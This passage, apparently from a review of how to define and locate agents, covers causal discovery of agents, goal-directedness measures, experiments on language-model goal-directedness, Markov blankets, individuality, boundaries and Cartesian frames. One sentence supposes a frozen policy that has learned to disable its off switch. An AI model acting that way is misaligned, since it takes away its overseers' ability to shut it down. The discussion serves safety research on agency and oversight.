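To test for this kind of adaptation, an experimenter has to change how the world works as well as what happens in it. Mechanism variables make this possible by representing the rules that ordinary variables follow. For a decision, the rule is the agent's policy. Arrows can run between mechanism variables and may form loops.

Suppose a mouse runs through the same maze many times and learns only from earlier runs. An experimenter who picks it up and moves it during one run is intervening on an ordinary variable, and the mouse could not have prepared for this. Making the floor slippery in every run is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to it. The experimenter finds out the mouse's policy by watching many runs after it has finished learning.

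### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four it slips to the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables form a chain:

D (choice) → X (position) → U (1 if the mouse gets the cheese, otherwise 0)

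The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left. The experimenter can change the ice, where the cheese usually is, or both.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if heading right | Chance of cheese if heading left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
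| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

To draw the arrows, the experimenter tests each ordered pair of variables by fixing all the others by intervention, changing the first and checking whether the second responds. With three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, there are 30 ordered pairs. Changing how slippery the ice is changes the mouse's policy, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. Changing where the cheese tends to be also changes the policy, so another arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. No arrows run the other way, because the mouse's policy does not affect the ice or the cheese's location.

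The mouse responds to the ice only because slipping affects its chance of getting the cheese. To separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what is merely useful to it, Kenton and colleagues define terminal arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if

1. it remains when the experimenter stops W from affecting anything further along the chain, and
2. it disappears when the experimenter stops V from affecting anything further along the chain.

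The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the experimenter hands out cheese nine times in ten wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping. The arrow from the cheese meets the first condition because U has no effects in the diagram. It also meets the second, because if the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice, that choice makes no difference and the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is.

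A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, its position is a chance variable, and the cheese is its utility.

The same procedure identifies the command as the decision for the robot with the slipping wheel, whose empowerment depended on whether the command or the wheel's movement counted as its action. If the robot learns, its commands will change when its goal moves, but the wheel will slip as often as before.

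### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers every arrow and every label, and assigns each decision to the right agent, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that affects at least one of its own utilities. These links join all of the agent's decisions and utilities into one cluster, and no link joins the clusters of two agents.
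2. Whenever the experimenter changes a mechanism, every agent adopts the best policy for the new situation, given the policies of the others.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows run only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable respond to its causes in any way.

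The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which says that nothing except a decision can pass the test. The theorem therefore does not show that the procedure avoids false positives in a system where something else might pass. The fifth assumption is realistic for a simulation but rarely for a physical machine.

Real learners often violate the second assumption. Langlois and Everitt showed, for example, that Q-learning ignores a supervisor who overrides its actions. It would keep the same policy if the supervisor intervened more often, so the experimenter would draw no arrow from the overriding rule to the policy. The experimenter would still find the decision, because the policy does respond to changes in the reward.

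Weaker conditions are enough to find a particular decision. The model must include something that the decision affects and that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. But under these conditions alone, the procedure may also label other variables as decisions.

### Thermostats and trained policies

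Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold. Because it does not adapt, the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat and the process that created it form an agent together.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once its parameters are frozen after training, a policy generally keeps behaving the same way even if its actions start to have different effects. The policy is therefore not an agent by itself, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

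They consider this an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It is awkward for an operator, who can switch off the policy but not the training that shaped it. A frozen policy is also not necessarily safe, because one that has learned to disable its off switch can still do so, whether or not it would adapt to a new kind of switch.

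### Adaptation within a conversation

A language model's parameters usually stay frozen while people use it, but its behaviour can change during a conversation. If a user explains that the command "left" now moves a robot to the right, the model may start writing "right" to move the robot left. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can explain such a change to them in words. It would be odd not to allow a language model the same explanation.

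Whether the model passes the test depends on what counts as one run of the experiment. If a run is a whole conversation, the model fails because it applies the same fixed rule for turning text into text in every run. If a run is a single exchange, the model may pass because the rule for the next exchange can depend on how earlier exchanges turned out.

Kenton and colleagues use a similar construction for a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The program's policy for the second choice depends on the first choice and its payout. If the analyst removes the first round from the diagram, that round's influence becomes an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the choice's mechanism. An analyst could treat the exchanges in a conversation the same way.

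*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition does not determine which variables are mechanisms. Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or right and walks towards it. If the modeller labels the cheese's location as a mechanism variable, the procedure finds an agent. If the modeller labels it as an ordinary variable, the procedure finds none, although the mouse behaves the same way.

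The objection is particularly serious for language models. An analyst can treat a message saying that "left" now means right as an ordinary input or as the way the model learns of a new mechanism. A model with frozen weights can therefore count as an agent by adapting within a conversation, but only if the analyst chooses the second reading.

There is some evidence that frozen language models change their behaviour when the consequences of their actions change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in all of its 100 attempts. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up only 17% of the time.

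This falls short of the full test, because the model could see on the map whether there was a door. Arghal and colleagues also never changed what the movement commands did. The model also adapted imperfectly. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a smaller, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The frozen model read a record of interventions, and the experimenters tried to decode from its internal state what an action affected or how long the effect took. The information they decoded in familiar cases did not give a stable answer when the mechanism changed in a new way. The experiment tested only what could be decoded, so the model might still have changed its actions.

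### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

Kenton and colleagues report two cases that break their first assumption. One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The person knows these preferences and acts, the robot watches and acts, and both receive the same utility. The procedure finds the right arrows, but it assigns all the decisions to a single agent because the shared utility connects them.

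This failure is unfortunate for safety research because a person and a robot cannot be told apart when the robot wants exactly what the person wants. They are still different agents in practice, since the robot may misjudge the person's preferences. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such agents by checking whether the policies for decisions attributed to a single agent depend on one another in a loop.

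In the other case, the procedure misses an agent. Suppose a customer decides whether to buy from a shop without knowing if the shop will honour its guarantee. Honouring it costs the shop nothing and benefits the customer, and a purchase benefits the shop. The shop's action does not affect its own utility, but its policy does, because customers avoid shops known to break their promises. The procedure labels both the shop's action and its profit as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to handle agents that learn to exert influence through their policies.

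### Leaving out a variable

Even when all five assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect:

blueprint → thermometer → correctness

The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders interpreted blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. So when the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility.

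| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| No blueprint | – | Decision | Utility |
| No correctness | Decision | Utility | – |

The thermometer can be a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on what else is in the model. If the model omits the blueprint, a change in the temperature scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer appears to adapt. Omitting the blueprint changes the meaning of the thermometer's mechanism variable from how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer to which thermometer gets built, which includes the designer's work.

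Kenton and colleagues consider none of the three labels a mistake. The designer did decide to make that thermometer, and did aim to produce it. They advise including the things one is concerned about, and using only variables that one knows how to measure and change, along with their mechanisms.

For the humanoid on its stepladder, the procedure's answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the model includes both the target angles and the torques, and engineers retrain the controller for a new task. The controller then chooses different target angles, but the motor drives keep the same stiffness and damping, so the target angles are the decision and the drives belong to the environment. If the modeller leaves out the target angles, the torques become the decision.

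Suppose the engineers also readjust the stiffness and damping for each new task, and the modeller counts their work as part of the system. The rule that produces the torques then adapts too, so torque is a second decision. Both decisions serve the same reward, so the procedure assigns the controller and the drives to one agent. The experiments can locate the boundary only after the modeller has chosen the variables and decided how much of the robot's history to include.

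### Agents and devices

An earlier proposal requires no interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat agency as a question about which kind of explanation best fits the behaviour an observer has seen. A device follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent pursues a goal. The observer starts by giving the two explanations equal probability and then updates with Bayes' rule:

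P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible device's next move depended on its previous move and the contents of the square ahead, which allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and sometimes made mistakes.

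A triangle running in circles was judged almost certainly a device, and one heading straight for the magenta balloon was judged an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, but was still judged an agent because few simple rules would have led it there.

The result also depended on whether the observer assumed that agents can switch goals. One triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch goals. The device explanation fitted better if the observer assumed that agents never switch, but the agent explanation fitted much better if the observer allowed for occasional switches.

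Kenton and colleagues object that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, every behaviour already has a very short description, and assuming a goal cannot shorten it. They also object that the observer considers only what the system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident may look like an agent.

The rock in the pipe is not a very good example of accidental optimality. Its behavior also has a short mechanical description, "it stays where it is", so an observer has little reason to prefer the explanation that the rock wants to block the water. The objection works better for a complicated device that happens to be ideal for some purpose.

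The two approaches also disagree about frozen policies. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well, so the network looks strongly like an agent even without searching ahead. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the frozen network is not an agent without its training process. The first description is more useful for playing against AlphaGo, while the second is more useful for predicting what would happen if the rules of go changed.

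*Agents and Devices* cannot find a boundary, because it assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. One could apply its method to the humanoid's controller and again to the controller with its drives, but the method would not determine which to test.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. Since a real agent may be imperfect, they consider every level of utility that it could achieve. For each level they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, and then choose whichever of these policies predicts best. For a single decision with n options, the score is

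E[ln m(d | o)] − ln(1/n)

where m(d | o) is the probability that the best-predicting policy gives to the actual decision d, given the observation o.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also goes towards it 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

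They tested the measure in a small gridworld with a cliff and a gusty wind. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four. At each size, they scored an optimal policy against the true reward and against the best-fitting utility function a neural network found.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
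| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which made it look as if it wanted only those.

The measure still depends on the boundary. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if the chosen target is its own actions. The humanoid's controller would appear perfectly directed towards the target angles it sends out, whatever happened to the robot. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes is not very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the modeller leaves out what the system actually pursues.

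*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win within an hour may play identically for most of a match. The paper also describes a mouse that will fall into a black hole wherever it goes. The mouse scores 0 for wanting to reach the black hole, as any other mouse would, because no behaviour can score higher. That seems acceptable for safety purposes, since such a mouse cannot affect the outcome. The problem of detail is harder to dismiss, because two goals that match in every test may lead to different behaviour later.

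Kenton and colleagues' test could also produce a graded result. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests comparing a system's performance with and without a change in its environment. The range of changes the system copes with measures its robustness, and the range of new goals it can adopt measures how easily people can redirect it.

### Experiments on language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

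goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block. They then used the model's errors to simulate the tower it would build if it took as much care in the full task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, a careful attempt would reach 18 cm and the model's own towers averaged 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 2/3.

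They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the rankings matter less than the method.

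The method assumes that the model is the agent and that its goal is the one in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

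This is suggestive but not conclusive, since about 87% of the moves were optimal in the real maze, which therefore explained the model's behaviour better than the reconstruction did. When Arghal and colleagues intervened by replacing activity in a single layer of the network, at the points where they had read off the maze, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They therefore did not find a small part of the network that controlled where the model went.

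Changing the text in which a model reasons has a clearer effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports interrupting models partway through their reasoning and inserting text that favoured their second choice of action. Models that had given their original choice a probability below 0.7 always switched to the second. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, they switched in 62.5% of cases.

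The reasoning text therefore helps determine what the model does, although it is not among the model's parameters. If an analyst draws the agent's boundary around the network alone, each word the model writes is an action, and its earlier reasoning is part of its environment.

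## Is there a boundary that does not depend on the observer?

Kenton and colleagues' experiments can locate an agent only after someone has chosen the variables. Biologists and philosophers have a similar problem with living things. Several have looked for a boundary that is a fact about the system itself, so that any observer with enough data would draw it in the same place. AI safety researchers have borrowed some of these ideas and added their own.

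The car on the winding road is a good test. Suppose a planner chooses the route, lane and speed, and a lane-keeping controller turns the wheels using the planner's choice and a camera's view of the road. A boundary that does not depend on the observer should place this controller either inside the agent or outside it.

### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, as a tool for statistical calculation. Take a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once one knows the values of the blanket, nothing else in the graph helps to predict the variable inside. If μ is the inside, b the blanket and φ everything else, then

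P(μ, φ | b) = P(μ | b) · P(φ | b)

The blanket includes the children's other parents because, once an effect is known, evidence for one of its causes can make another less likely. If a car has drifted across its lane, learning that there was a strong side wind makes a steering fault less likely.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others give Markov blankets a larger role in the free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimising an upper bound on how surprising their sensations are. The theory divides the world into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket contains sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Some of this literature treats the blanket as a physical boundary, like a cell membrane, that an organism loses when it dies.

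In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) separate these two uses. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" would be a feature of the world. They accept Pearl blankets but argue that Friston blankets need extra assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

One example is a 2013 simulation in which Friston let particles move through a fluid until they formed a clump. Friston then drew a graph of the electrochemical influences between the particles, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced their Markov blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane. But the graph left out the Newtonian forces between the particles, and Friston had decided in advance how many particles the inside would contain.

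The same thing happens in any graph, because one has to choose the inside before finding its blanket. In a simple graph of the car, arrows run from the planner and the camera to lane-keeping, and from lane-keeping and the wind to the car's position.

| What counts as inside | Its Markov blanket |
| --- | --- |
| Planner | Lane-keeping, camera |
| Lane-keeping | Planner, camera, position, wind |
| Planner and lane-keeping | Camera, position, wind |

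All three blankets are correct, and they come from the same graph with the same probabilities. Lane-keeping is an active state if the planner is the inside, but the planner becomes a sensory state if lane-keeping is the inside.

Two of these blankets include the wind, which is not part of the car. Bruineberg and colleagues raise the same problem using the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons respond both to the doctor's hammer and to commands from the patient's brain. If the brain's command is treated as the inside, the blanket includes the hammer. The blanket also depends on how detailed the graph is. If the patient's tendon is added between the hammer and the neurons, it replaces the hammer in the blanket.

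In their commentary *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcomed the distinction but thought it too sharp, preferring a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Kiefer and Hohwy also challenged Bruineberg and colleagues' view of blankets in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Bruineberg, Dołęga and Dewhurst (2022) were evidently not persuaded, judging by the title of their reply to the commentaries, *The Emperor Is Naked*.

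A continuum seems reasonable, since a model that predicts well is some evidence about how the world is arranged. But it does not tell us which boundary to use for the car. Even if every arrow in the graph were real, there would be three real blankets to choose from. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, who use blankets to find the limits of the mind in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, accept this kind of result. On their account, boundaries are nested and some extend beyond the individual to include things in the environment. The lane-keeping controller could then be inside one genuine boundary and outside another, and a designer computing an impact penalty would still have to pick one.

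*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the division between inside and outside with a density that varies continuously through space. This may suit organisms with fuzzy edges, but an action set must be a definite list, so a designer would have to choose the density at which the agent ends.

### Individuals that carry information forward

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The definition is meant to cover cases such as an ant colony, which has no skin and most of whose workers never reproduce, and a virus, which can copy itself only by using the machinery of a cell it has infected. It is also meant to be usable by visitors to another planet who know little about its life forms. Under this definition, individuality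 can be a matter of degree, and individuals can contain other individuals.

Let Sₙ be the state of a system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Krakauer and colleagues build their measures from mutual information:

- **Organismal individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- **Colonial individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.
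- **Environmental determination**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the state of the system.

A toy version of the car shows how these behave. The road has two lanes. At each step, the planner keeps its target lane with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Lane-keeping adopts the planner's target from one step earlier, and the car's position follows lane-keeping one step later. The model includes nothing else, and all values are in bits.

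| What counts as the system | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Lane-keeping | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Planner and lane-keeping | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Planner, lane-keeping and position | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0 |

The entire model, including the car's position on the road, has the most individuality. Krakauer and colleagues concede that neither individuality measure can fall as a system grows, and that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty on size. In this example, that penalty would determine the boundary. Adding lane-keeping to the planner raises the organismal score by 0.47 bits, and so does adding the position. Both therefore belong to the individual if the penalty per part is less than 0.47 bits, and the individual is the planner alone if it is more.

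Environmental determination is a little more helpful because it can fall as a system grows. Adding the planner to lane-keeping lowers it from 0.47 to 0, which suggests that lane-keeping is incomplete by itself. But the planner alone already scores 0, so the measure gives no reason to add lane-keeping to the planner.

In the table, lane-keeping also has the same organismal score as the planner, although it only copies the planner's choice. Its present state predicts its next state because the planner rarely switches, but setting its present state by hand would not change its next state. In *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, Bourrat objects on similar grounds that the measures capture association, not causation, and derives a causal alternative. If we intervened to set each part of the toy car at random, lane-keeping's own score would fall to 0. The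 planner and lane-keeping would still score higher together than the planner does alone, because the planner's state determines lane-keeping's next state.

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tried integrated information (Φ), a causal measure that can fall when a system grows. Φ measures how much of a system's power over its own past and future states cutting it in two at its weakest point would remove. The boundary goes around the set of parts with the highest Φ.

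Aguilera and colleagues applied this to a model with a sensor, a motor and an environment, and varied the strength of the feedback between motor and sensor. The boundary enclosed only the sensor and motor when the feedback was strong, but also included the environment when it was weak. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moved back and forth from one moment to the next. They suggest that this movement is a sign of agency, since an agent opens and closes loops with its surroundings.

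This gives a definite answer for a given set of variables. But a car's boundary might then include lane-keeping on a bend and exclude it a moment later on a straight. An impact penalty would be hard to interpret if its action set and no-op kept changing.

Cars also move, which makes it awkward to draw a boundary around a fixed set of variables. If the variables describe patches of road, the car occupies different patches at different times, depending on where it turned. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, therefore treat entities as patterns across space and time, such as the small shapes called gliders that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. An entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have been in the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and had a different next state, so that what the entity does can't be predicted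 from its surroundings alone.

By this definition, a steering correction can be an action of the car if lane-keeping is part of the entity. If the entity is the planner, lane-keeping is part of the surroundings that must stay the same in the comparison. Biehl and Polani leave the choice of entities to a separate criterion, so their definition can identify an entity's actions only after someone has chosen the entity.

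### Boundaries that leak

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* adapts Markov blankets for AI safety. It describes the boundary of a living system as an approximate blanket with a direction, and divides the world into four parts:

- the viscera (V), which are the inside of the system;
- the active boundary (A), which the viscera mainly control, and which carries the system's actions;
- the passive boundary (P), which the environment mainly controls, and which carries its perceptions;
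- the environment (E).

Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks as flows of information. Infiltration at step t is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration is the information in the environment about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the system's present state already provides. Exfiltration is the corresponding flow of information from the viscera to the environment and passive boundary, bypassing the active boundary. For the system to count as living, the viscera and boundary must also make decisions that maintain the arrangement.

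Allowing for leaks is an improvement, because no cell or car is perfectly sealed. The measure can also show that a boundary is badly drawn. Suppose each stretch of road bends left or right at random, lane-keeping steers by what its camera has just recorded, and the planner's map does not show the bends. The planner is the viscera in each of these arrangements.

| Active boundary | Passive boundary | Environment | Infiltration per step |
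| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's commands | Map | Lane-keeping, camera, road | 0 bits |
| Lane-keeping | Map | Camera, road | 1 bit |
| Lane-keeping | Map, camera | Road | 0 bits |

The middle arrangement leaks because the bend's effect on lane-keeping doesn't pass through the passive boundary. Moving the camera into the passive boundary stops the leak, but so does moving lane-keeping into the environment. Requiring low leakage therefore rules out separating lane-keeping from the camera, but it doesn't settle whether both belong to the agent.

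The result also depends on which histories the observer averages over. If the road never bent, the middle arrangement would leak nothing either. To learn whether a boundary would hold under unusual conditions, the observer has to include histories with those conditions.

Requiring the system to maintain itself does not settle whether lane-keeping is part of it. Without lane-keeping, the car would soon crash and destroy the planner, but organisms also depend on things outside themselves, such as oxygen. A planner that sensibly leaves lane-keeping switched on meets the requirement too, because it is maintaining itself with help from its environment.

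Dividing the boundary into active and passive parts is also difficult, because both sides may control the same feature. Critch suggests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, which averages how much each side adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. Suppose the planner's choice alone predicts 0.1 bits of the car's steering, the road alone predicts 0.6 bits, and both together predict 1 bit. The planner adds 0.1 bits when counted first and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits when counted second, so its share is 0.25 bits. The road's share is 0.75 bits.

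The steering would then belong to the passive boundary, as something the car perceives. On a straight motorway with frequent lane changes, the shares might be reversed and the steering would count as an action. The method always gives an answer, but the answer can change with the road, which would seem strange to a designer who wanted a stable list of the car's actions.

### Actions that matter far away

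A person's skin constantly exchanges heat with air molecules and collides with them, but few people would call these interactions actions. John Wentworth's idea of optimisation at a distance explains why. In a causal graph of the world, he looks for systems that steer variables far from themselves, where "far" means that many layers of other variables lie in between. Most details are lost across these layers, leaving only a small summary. Wentworth proposes to define a system's actions as the part of this summary that the system controls.

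Detail can disappear very quickly. If each layer passes on a yes-or-no signal but gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.53 bits of information remain after one layer, 0.08 after five and about 0.0001 after twenty. If every layer copies the signal perfectly, the full 1 bit remains.

The proposal also excludes rocks. Any object trivially "optimises" its own behaviour, since one can say that a rock wants to do whatever it does, but a rock steers nothing far away. Requiring distance narrows the definition because many preferences about nearby things correspond to no distant goal. Every distant goal, however, is equivalent to a nearby one, because an agent can work backwards from the goal and score each of its immediate actions by the expected result.

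This gives the most appealing answer so far for the car. Its route and arrival time leave a trace after it reaches the airport, but its hundreds of small steering corrections leave almost none. The car's actions are therefore things like "take the coast road", and they stay the same whether or not the boundary includes the lane-keeping controller. An observer can move the boundary some way in either direction and still describe the same agent.

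But someone still has to choose the distant variables. If the observer cares about a cyclist at the edge of the road, the corrections matter a great deal. Side effects are especially hard to handle this way, because by definition the agent is not steering towards them, and many happen close by.

The summary also does not determine what it means to do nothing. Small steering corrections are irrelevant to it, but a crash is not, because the people waiting at the airport will find out about it. A designer who needs a no-op therefore still has to decide whether lane-keeping stops along with the agent.

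### Cartesian frames

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) provide a way to calculate what changes when the boundary moves, rather than looking for the correct boundary. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment and an outcome in each cell.

In their example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway. The driver values the seaside trip at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway at 5 in any weather. An agent can *ensure* a result if one of its options leads to that result in every column. The driver can ensure a value of 5 by taking the highway. After discovering a country road worth 6 in any weather, the driver can ensure 6.

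Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations on such tables:

- **Committing** deletes rows, because the agent has given up some of its options.
- **Assuming** deletes columns, because the modeller has ruled out some states of the environment.
- **Externalising** moves a choice from the agent to the environment.
- **Internalising** moves a choice from the environment to the agent.

They also prove that any smaller agent within a larger one is the result of committing and then externalising. For instance, to get from a company to its sales department, one first drops the options that the department never takes part in, then treats everyone else's choices as part of the department's environment.

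A two-by-two version of the car example shows how these operations change what the agent can ensure. As the car approaches a bend, the planner chooses the speed, and lane-keeping is part of the environment.

| | Lane-keeping follows the bend | Lane-keeping goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Arrives late | Ends in a ditch |
| Fast | Arrives on time | Crashes |

The planner can prevent a crash by going slowly, but it cannot ensure that the car stays on the road, because that depends on the column.

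Internalising the lane-keeping controller turns the table into a single column with four rows, one for each combination of speed and steering. The agent can now ensure any of the four outcomes, including staying on the road and including a crash at full speed. Externalising the steering takes this power away again. (The formal operation produces four columns, because lane-keeping might respond to the speed, but what the planner can ensure is the same as before.)

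If the four-option agent commits to following the bend, two rows remain, and it can ensure arriving late or arriving on time. If we instead assume in the original table that lane-keeping always follows the bend, one column remains, with the same two outcomes. The car that commits to following the bend and the planner that assumes lane-keeping will do so therefore have the same table. The location of the boundary matters only if lane-keeping might not follow the bend. That possibility is a danger to the planner, whereas the car as a whole can choose whether it happens.

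A frame also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If the table records only whether the car stays on the road, the "slow" and "fast" rows become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as a single option, so the planner no longer has a choice.

The framework treats every frame as equally legitimate and does not determine which side of the boundary the controller is on. It also does not yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. A designer who knows that lane-keeping fails once in a million bends can therefore only keep the failure column or delete it, and this choice greatly changes what the planner can ensure.

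### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame. If so, a better definition alone would not resolve the difficulties so far. The paper starts from a common definition, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. It argues that each of these four properties depends on a choice the observer makes.

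**Individuality.** They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. It makes sense to count the stick as part of the person for some activities but not for others. They also cite Jiang's finding that quantities such as the optimal policy change with the boundary.

A bird is the source of its own wing flaps, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues draw on Kenton and colleagues to show that the observer's choice of variables can determine whether a causal model contains an agent at all. For example, if the model omits the planner, steering seems to originate in the lane-keeping controller.

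A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C behaves as if that were its goal. More generally, any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to call some goals meaningful and others not.

**Adaptivity.** The lane-keeping controller steers differently on every bend but always applies the same rule. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

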